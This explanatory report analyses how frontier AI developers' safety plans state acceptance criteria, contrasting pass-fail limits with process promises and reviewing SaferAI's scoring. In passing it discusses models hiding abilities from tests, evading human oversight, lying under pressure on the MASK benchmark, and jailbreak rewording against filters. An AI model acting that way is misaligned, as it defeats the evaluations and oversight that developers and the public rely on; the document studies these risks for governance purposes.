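# Pass-fail acceptance criteria and process promises in frontier AI safety plans

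## Safety plans and the two kinds of promise they make

A frontier AI safety plan is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. These risks include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) sets it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary.

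Developers make two kinds of promise in these plans. Here is an invented example of each:

- We will not deploy a model unless the yearly chance that it causes a mass-casualty event is below X.
- We will write a risk assessment and consult outside experts before we deploy a model.

To prove that a company had broken the promise about yearly chance, a critic would need a sound estimate that a deployed model's risk was X or higher. A year without a disaster would not settle the matter, and neither would a disaster, since an event with a one-in-a-million chance can still happen. The promise to consult is much easier to check, because a critic needs only the date of deployment and proof that on that date no assessment existed or nobody had spoken to an expert. But the company would fully keep that promise even if it wrote its assessment, the experts put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event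 at one in ten, and it deployed anyway.

The clause about yearly chance is a pass-fail criterion, which means that the company states a condition in advance, evidence can show that the condition is unmet, and a decision depends on the result. The clause about experts is a process promise, which the company keeps by carrying out a procedure, whatever the procedure finds. X is the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally, a developer states its tolerance as the probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period. To apply the criterion, the company compares X with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

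### Where the plans came from

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first plan that September. Anthropic has revised it many times since, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned safety plans from a habit of a few companies into an industry norm. The UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, named 16 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety plan before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025,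 according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published plans.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, obliges signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The phrase doesn't specify who decides this, but a later paragraph largely leaves it to the companies, which will have processes to develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". When a company defines its thresholds, it should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company will not develop or deploy the model. A note at the end adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been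 breached."

Together, these sentences describe a pass-fail criterion. The company sets a threshold in advance, checks whether the model has crossed it, and makes a decision based on the result. However, the commitments don't specify a figure or a fixed quantity to measure. Signatories may define their thresholds by the model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or other factors. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. A company could therefore honour the commitments with a plan that put no limit on risk itself. Companies also had no outside standard to adopt. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its review that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, and Alaga and colleagues observed that each developer therefore decides for itself.

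### How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

METR found that nine of the twelve plans set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer starts with threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI model to a catastrophe, such as a novice building a known pathogen with a chatbot's help. It works out what a model would have to be able to do for each route. It then tests its models for those abilities, typically before release, and in many plans during training and after release too.

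If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run without restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, make misuse harder. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back. Nine plans contain a condition for halting deployment, and eight contain one for halting development.

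OpenAI's biology thresholds, which METR quotes from the 2025 version of the company's plan, are an example. A model is at the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the "Critical" level by carrying out the whole engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent without human intervention, once it is connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for High models and starting in development for Critical ones.

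The comparison with 2021 relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist anyway. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen adds a lot of risk compared with the tools of 2021, but almost none if a rival's model already does the same, however dangerous both may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the risk-management group SaferAI, found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

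"Meaningful help to novices" is also hard to measure directly, so developers use measurable stand-ins. A risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge, stands in for how dangerous the model is. A control indicator, such as the share of attacks a safeguard stops, stands in for how well the safeguard works. (SaferAI calls these "key risk indicators" and "key control indicators".) Stelling and colleagues want developers to join the two in if-then pairs. To take an invented example, if a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a virology test, then its filters must stop 99% of attempts at misuse. These figures mean little unless the developer also shows, by modelling how harm would come about, that filters of that quality would keep the residual risk within its tolerance.

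### When a model can no longer be called incapable

To justify a release, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases typically rely on. An inability argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

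Inability is the simplest of these arguments because it makes the quality of the safeguards nearly irrelevant. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, a filter that misses some harmful requests does little damage, so a developer that relies on this argument never has to decide how good a filter should be. The argument does depend on tests that draw out everything the model can do, and it would fail if the model hid its abilities.

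Frontier developers are losing that option. In June 2025, OpenAI was adding safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

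For a model like this, the release decision rests on the safeguards, so the plan needs a standard for them. The April 2025 text of the *Preparedness Framework* says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. (This wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version.) An outsider can check the claim that Astra crossed the capability threshold against OpenAI's description of that threshold, but can't check "sufficiently" in a comparable way, because the phrase gives neither a share of attacks that the safeguards must stop nor an amount of risk that may remain. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that third parties then have trouble scrutinising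 that tolerance.

Anthropic's argument is more elaborate but has a similar difficulty. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) through eight numbered claims. One, close to an inability argument, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, about alignment, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Others concern control, for instance that catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". These claims are much more informative than a bare assurance because a critic can attack each one separately. But they express probabilities in words, and a reader who accepted all of them would still need to know what level of risk is acceptable.

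### The parts of a pass-fail criterion

A full criterion has five parts: the quantity, the limit, the method and the confidence it must provide, the decision that follows, and the judge. The invented clause about yearly chance has only a quantity, a limit and a decision, all loosely defined.

To define the quantity it is limiting, the company has to specify how many deaths count as a "mass-casualty event", whether it means total or marginal risk, and whether it counts one model or everything it has on the market. The limit, X, is useless without a method for producing the estimate and a rule about confidence. Suppose X is 1 in 10,000, and the experts' best guess is 1 in 20,000, but they cannot rule out 1 in 500. The model passes if the rule is that the best guess must fall below X, but it probably fails if the experts must be 95% sure that the risk is below X. Unless the company fixes the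 rule beforehand, it could choose between these outcomes after seeing the estimate.

A decision stated as "we will not deploy" covers a new release, but not a model already in use that turns out to be riskier than anyone thought, or one that the company runs only internally. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what measures companies should take after a breach, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the 2025 summit in France, lists the same question as open.

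Under OpenAI's April 2025 text, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the criterion is met. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The criterion still has meaning, but outsiders depend on the company's own account of whether it was met.

With the gaps filled, the clause might read: "We will not deploy a model, internally or externally, unless an independent panel, using our published method, is 95% confident that it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The panel will repeat the estimate every year, and we will withdraw any model that fails." Whether anyone could produce such an estimate is a separate and serious problem.

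### Four kinds of clause

Most real clauses are further from the harm than this. They fall on a four-step scale, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| What the clause fixes | Example | Evidence of a breach | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk itself | The yearly chance of a mass-casualty event stays below 1 in 10,000 | A sound estimate above the limit | Whether anyone can make a sound estimate |
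| A measured stand-in | Filters stop 99% of attacks in a standard test | A test result of 98% | How much harm the remaining attacks could do |
| A list of safeguards | The model runs only with an input filter, an output filter and a usage monitor | A missing filter | How well the filters work |
| A procedure | The safety team reviews every model before release | A release without a review | What the team found, and whether anyone acted on it |

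Further down the table, breaches are easier to prove but are weaker evidence of danger. An auditor could quickly establish that a filter is missing, but a company with all its filters in place may still be running an unacceptable risk. Limits on risk, limits on stand-ins and lists of safeguards can all serve as pass-fail criteria if a decision depends on the result, but a procedure alone cannot, because no finding counts as a failure.

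A promise can be pass-fail without including a number. OpenAI's first plan, from 2023, allowed deployment only of models with a "post-mitigation score" of "medium" or below, on a scale from low to critical. The rule gave no probability, but releasing a model that OpenAI had graded "high" after safeguards would have broken it, and nobody would have needed to estimate the odds of a catastrophe to see that. The rule's weakness was that OpenAI assigned the grades itself.

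Conversely, a company might promise to run its full set of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The figure is exact, and an outsider could verify it. But the promise doesn't limit how dangerous the model can be, because the company keeps it by running the tests, even if the results are alarming. Computing power is also an unreliable guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that more computing power has so far gone with greater ability, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk and points to recent progress in algorithms. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* disagreed about much else but widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

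Some sentences in the published plans promise neither a result nor a procedure. xAI, for example, says its plan outlines the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the plans, applied to steps as serious as pausing development. If a company says only that it may pause, no evidence could show that it had broken its word.

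## What current plans say counts as acceptable risk

An acceptance clause is the part of a safety plan that sets out when the company may deploy a model or continue developing it. In their current plans, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all promise to hold a model back if too much risk remains once safeguards are in place, but none of them gives a figure for how much is too much. Anthropic's standard is instead a "strong argument" that the company has to make. xAI used to be a partial exception. In August 2025 it published numerical limits on how often its models answer forbidden questions and how often they lie under pressure, but it had removed both limits by the end of June 2026.

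### Promises to keep risk acceptable

OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets how severe the harm must be, but not what probability of it OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI is more specific about how it reaches a decision. For each plausible way a deployment could lead to severe harm, it picks safeguards, decides how to measure whether each one works, and sets an "efficacy threshold". It then reports the results and assesses the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group weighs this report alongside the model's abilities and the risk that other companies' models already create. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

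The efficacy thresholds could supply the pass-fail criteria that the headline promise lacks. If a filter has to stop a certain share of attacks, a test can show that it doesn't. But OpenAI leaves the thresholds out of the plan. It promises to publish information about the safeguards on its most capable models, though it may summarise or redact this information and need not include the thresholds. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the parts on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so the plan "isn't much of a commitment".

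An outsider would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the clause. If researchers found a way round the filters that worked one time in ten, OpenAI could accept the finding and still maintain that the remaining risk was small enough. The evidence would be much better if the advisory group called the safeguards inadequate in an internal memo and OpenAI then released the model with no changes.

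The rule for models at the Critical level is more specific. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model, including training, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the plan before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Eleven days later it said that it was preparing another version of the plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It does not appear to have published that version yet, so the April 2025 text probably still applies.

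OpenAI published a second, newer plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the newer plan, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". This is circular, because the company's only test for a sufficient reduction is that the resulting risk is acceptable.

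The newer plan covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it sorts models into tiers by what they can do and attaches no probability to any tier.

OpenAI has to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If it published those conditions and tied a decision to them, critics would have pass-fail criteria for that model.

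Google DeepMind's clause has the same gap but more structure. The latest edition listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page is version 3.1, from April 2026. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached none of the capability thresholds counts as acceptable straight away, because it should be unable to contribute much to a catastrophe (an inability argument). Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company has to be satisfied with both the model's deployment safeguards and its security.

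For deployment, Google DeepMind must judge that safeguards have brought "the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level". Elsewhere it defines this risk more exactly as "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment". That is a marginal probability, so the company could set a numerical limit for it, but it doesn't. Its judgement may also depend on what rivals have released, since it treats the added risk as probably low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. A model could therefore fail the test and later pass with the same safeguards because another developer had released a similar model with few safeguards.

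Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the think tank RAND. It recommends level "2+" for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully replace a team of its AI researchers. These levels resemble a list of safeguards, and an auditor could find that one was missing. But that would not prove a breach, because the company can accept a lower level. It can do so if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

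The 2026 text, version 3.1, is somewhat tighter than the 2025 one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) put the words "for example" before its conditions for accepting a dangerous model, which left room for accepting one on other grounds. Version 3.1 omits those words. It also allows external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. Google DeepMind would clearly break this promise if it released a model without that finding, but not if the finding was mistaken. The clause is worded as a limit on risk, but an outsider could prove only that the company had skipped the promised process.

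### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta tries to describe an acceptable model. It published the second version of its plan on 8 April 2026 and introduced it in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that could bring them about. For instance:

- **Outcome:** someone uses AI to find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
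- **Threat scenario:** the AI finds flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, for far less money or time.
- **Enabling ability:** the AI can reliably find and exploit flaws in real, complex code.

Meta tests for the ability, simulates the scenario, and gives the model a risk level before safeguards. A model is "high" if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Every other model is "moderate or lower".

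Meta will deploy high and critical models "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. Meta's use of "sufficient" is more specific than OpenAI's because Meta says the mitigations must leave the model unable to substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. A critic could test that without estimating the chance of an attack. If novices using the safeguarded model got much further through the steps of making a pathogen than novices without it, Meta would struggle to argue that the model met the standard.

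Meta's clause is the easiest of the four current ones to test, but people would still argue over "substantially", for which Meta gives no figure. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, so a critic could not be sure of testing the same thing. The company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision.

Oddly, Meta qualifies its security promise more heavily for the more dangerous class of models. It says it will tighten access to the weights of high-risk models to prevent theft or tampering, but for critical-risk models it promises this only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

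Meta has applied the clause at least twice, in different words. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", its assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* placed a version with stronger reasoning within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold when deployed in the same assistant. The second wording is more useful because a reader can look up what "moderate or lower" means and dispute it. Both conclusions cover only deployment in Meta AI, and neither would justify releasing the weights.

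### Criteria for misalignment

Loss of control is harder to write a criterion for, because nobody can list in advance what an uncontrolled system might do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 plan had thresholds for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control, but the company called these "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and wrote, "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". A model could have crossed them without being judged acceptable or unacceptable under the plan.

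That statement is now out of date. Version 3.1 has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the details of its own deployment. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then accepts the model if safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for misalignment to cause significant harm.

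This second route is an alignment argument. Its phrase "very unlikely" is the closest any of Google DeepMind's acceptance criteria comes to a probability, but some readers would take it to mean 1 in 10 and others 1 in 10,000. The condition applies to external deployment and to high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research, but it does not stop the company from developing the model further.

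Meta counts the failure of a means of control as the catastrophic outcome, so it doesn't have to predict the harm that might follow. So far it covers losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. In one scenario, a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict how it behaves once deployed. Researchers could observe that long before anybody came to harm, so Meta could fail this criterion on ordinary evidence. The weakness is again that Meta gives no figure for how often the tests would have to be wrong.

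### xAI's numerical limits

xAI began with more numbers than any of these companies. In a draft plan of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed eleven example thresholds for its future Grok models. They were placeholders, written in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the company said it would choose the real benchmarks and limits later. When xAI (2025) issued the finished plan on 20 August, only one of the eleven had survived, and the company had added a new one.

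| What xAI would measure | Example limit in the draft | Limit in the finished plan |
|---|---|---|
| Score on practical virology questions (VCT) | 15% | None |
| Score on hazardous biology questions (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | None |
| Score on hazardous cybersecurity questions (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | None |
| Score on repairing laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | None |
| Score on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | None |
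| Score on hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | None |
| Four measures of the model's values, such as whether it favours gaining power | One limit for each | None |
| Rate of lying under pressure (MASK) | Below 50% | Below 1 in 2 |
| Rate of answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | Below 1 in 20 |

Some of the limits xAI dropped from its draft plan would have been hard to meet. The draft reported that GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio, where the suggested maximum was 65%, and that the best language models scored 35.4% on the virology test, where the suggested maximum was 15%. A leading model could presumably have passed only if its safeguards made it refuse many of the questions. In the final plan, xAI kept most of these tests but did not count any result on them as a failure.

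Both limits that xAI adopted apply to indirect measures of risk. The first is "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20" on a set of restricted questions that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second is "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

A test result could show that either limit was not met, which is not true of any of the current clauses. MASK is a published benchmark, so outsiders can run it on a released model, but they depend on xAI's own report for the limit based on the restricted questions, which are internal to the company.

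Meeting the limits would have been weak evidence of safety, though. If a model answers just under 1 in 20 restricted questions, a user who rewords a question 20 times, with an independent chance of success each time, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but the limit does not measure this effect. xAI also did not specify whether the questions would come with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, though it was able to test with them. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the plan, xAI gave the model thousands of criminal requests in several languages, both with and without jailbreaks. The MASK limit would have allowed a model that lied 49% of the time to pass.

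xAI also never stated what would happen if a model went over a limit. It called the limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which implies that a failing model stays on the shelf. But the February draft had gone further and counted safeguards as adequate only when Grok's scores stayed inside the limits, and xAI dropped that rule from the finished plan. It kept a passage allowing that, for some releases, "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. On that reading, a failed test was one consideration among several.

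xAI soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that apparently did poorly on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The post objects that the MASK limit applied to every deployment, with no exception for coding. It also notes that xAI did not report whether it had met the limit on restricted questions, and calls both limits "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety.

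Both of the post's criticisms seem right. A limit of 1 in 2 on lying has little to do with whether people could lose control of an AI system. But because xAI had written down a number, a critic could check a particular release against it, which nobody can do with "sufficiently minimize".

### How xAI dropped its limits

xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits when it first revised its plan, on 30 December 2025, to comply with a new California law. It repeated its August promise to add more thresholds but had not added any.

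The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes the numbers. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". It gives no reason for the change. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had reported in April that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack, so trouble with refusals is not an obvious reason. But those results came from a general set of harmful requests and do not show how the model did on the restricted biology and chemistry questions.

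The new clause is stronger in one respect, because it makes acceptable risk a condition for developing, selling or using a model. The old limits applied only to deployment, and xAI did not say what would happen if a model exceeded them. xAI also now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to leave a margin of safety. However, the new clause does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

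xAI's wording is close to OpenAI's, and two sentences on residual risk match the *Frontier Governance Framework* from a month earlier word for word. One of them mentions reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI then describes its tiers, but xAI's plan never does. A critic could show that xAI had broken the new promise by proving that it released a model without making any determination. If xAI had made one, the critic would have no published standard for showing that it was wrong.

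### The other plans, and a comparison

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' plans also covered Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic, which may have revised their plans since. In those versions, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its capability thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards, and Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. As with OpenAI's plan, the wording is debatable, so to show a breach a critic would have to convince others that the safeguards were not "appropriate" or that the risk could not be "sufficiently" mitigated. NVIDIA scores a model's risk from 1 to 5 and applies more scrutiny to higher scores, so a critic would have to show that a review was missing.

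Magic's plan uses an exact test score to trigger a procedure. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards in place before it develops the model much further or releases it. An outsider could check the score, but the threshold doesn't limit how dangerous the model can be.

| Company and version | Acceptance clause | Kind of clause | Number | Decision if unmet |
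|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risk itself, no limit given | For severity only | No deployment; for Critical models, no further development |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Residual risk within "acceptable risk levels" | Risk itself, no limit given | For severity only | No deployment |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | Risk itself, no limit given; flexible list of safeguards for security | None for risk | No external deployment |
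| Meta, April 2026 | Risk reduced to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Risk itself, limit described in words | None for risk | No deployment; for critical models, no further development |
| xAI, August 2025 (replaced) | Few restricted answers, limited lying | Measured stand-ins | 1 in 20; 1 in 2 | Not stated |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | Risk itself, no limit given | None | No development, sale or use |
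| Microsoft, 2025 | No risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Risk itself, no limit given | None | Pause |
| Amazon, 2025 | Appropriate safeguards for models past a threshold | Safeguards, not fixed in advance | None | No deployment |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Scrutiny in proportion to a risk score | Procedure | Score of 1 to 5 | More scrutiny |
| Magic, 2024 | Danger tests and safeguards ready once a model codes well enough | Procedure | 50% on a coding test | No release or major development until ready |

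## How SaferAI measured the missing risk tolerances

The most detailed evidence that safety plans lack numerical limits comes from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' plans on 65 criteria. They found that no plan stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. This finding is solid because anyone can check it by reading the plans. A related claim that no company had set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse conflicts with the plan xAI had at the time.

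### How the scoring worked

SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, published its first ratings in October 2024. Those ratings counted anything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards. SaferAI later narrowed its scope to the safety plans, partly because a plan is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may record something the company did only once. It also did so because large companies publish far more than small ones. By July 2025 SaferAI had a new set of ratings with 65 criteria, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for stressing safety, such as Anthropic, were far from having strong practices.

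Stelling and colleagues again used 65 criteria in the latest version of their study, revised in 2026. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them with safeguards, and how it governs the process. They scored twelve plans on every criterion, which produced 780 scores.

Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores. A plan gets 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough ones. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a hedged one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two colleagues checked all the scores for consistency. For every score, the team published the relevant quotations, its reasoning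 and a suggested improvement.

Amazon, for example, never states a risk tolerance, but it describes its capability thresholds as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". The scorers treated this as an implied tolerance and gave Amazon 25% for having one in words, but 0% on both criteria that require numbers. They advised Amazon to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

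Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That figure comes from the tables; some passages of the text still give 51%, from an earlier version. They take this as evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything new. On risk tolerance, though, there is almost nothing to copy, and the same company would score 23%, one point more than Meta already does.

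### Naming a harm without limiting its probability

Three equally weighted criteria make up 80% of the tolerance score: whether the plan describes a tolerance at least in words, whether it attaches a probability to a harmful scenario, and whether it quantifies both probability and severity. The remaining 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance.

| Company | Tolerance in words | Scenario with a probability | Figures for both probability and severity | How the tolerance was chosen | Tolerance score |
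|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Meta earned 75% for stating its risk tolerance in words because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. The list doesn't include the probability at which Meta would hold a model back. Under SaferAI's checklist, a company can express its tolerance as a scenario, so a plan can score well on this criterion by naming a harm without stating how much risk is acceptable. Even a perfect description in words, with no probability and no account of how the company chose it,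 would bring the overall tolerance score to only about 27%.

SaferAI's example of a numerical tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. One such sentence, applied to every area of risk, could satisfy all three main criteria.

The few marks above zero for probability are probably generous. OpenAI got 10% for putting numbers on what counts as severe harm, and Meta got 10% for hoping that its plan would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", but neither company had attached a probability to anything.

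The scores for how companies chose their tolerances are less informative. SaferAI asked whether a company had consulted the public or regulators, and whether it had justified accepting more risk than other industries do. Google DeepMind got some credit for drawing on research and on information shared in industry forums, and every other company scored zero. But a company that has never stated a tolerance can hardly justify how that tolerance compares with aviation's, so many of these zeros follow from the earlier ones.

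A company's overall score is a poor guide to whether it has set a limit on risk. Anthropic ranked first overall but scored 7% on tolerance. The tolerance criteria make up less than 9% of the total, and a plan with no numerical tolerance would gain less than five points by adding a perfect one. A company could climb the ranking more easily by appointing a risk officer and setting up a committee.

### Numbers for abilities and safeguards

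Companies did slightly better at putting numbers on risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for how dangerous a model is. Four of the twelve scored 25% for numerical thresholds, and the rest scored 10% or less. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself was unusually exact. A model would cross it if it produced a generation's worth of progress (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. This threshold helps show when a model has become more dangerous, but it doesn't limit how much risk OpenAI may accept afterwards.

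SaferAI also gave credit for measurable tests without a pass mark. Amazon proposed controlled trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't, and promised safeguards if the model gave "material uplift", but didn't say how much uplift was material. Amazon still scored 25%, the same as Magic, which named an exact score on a programming test.

No company scored above 10% on limits for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues wrote that no plan contained a measurable threshold, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed or that the model refuses more than 99% of the time.

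Both of the finished plans that xAI published in 2025 set a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions. This is the same kind of limit as SaferAI's second example, though looser. Yet xAI scored 0% on the criterion, a mark SaferAI reserves for plans that don't mention the matter at all. OpenAI, which leaves its efficacy thresholds out of its plan, scored 10%.

As worded, the criterion requires a safeguard limit to match each threshold of dangerous ability, and xAI's answer rate had no such threshold. This is a good reason for a low mark but not for zero, and it doesn't support the broader statement that nobody had set a measurable limit. It would be more accurate to say that no company had matched measured levels of danger with measured levels of protection against misuse.

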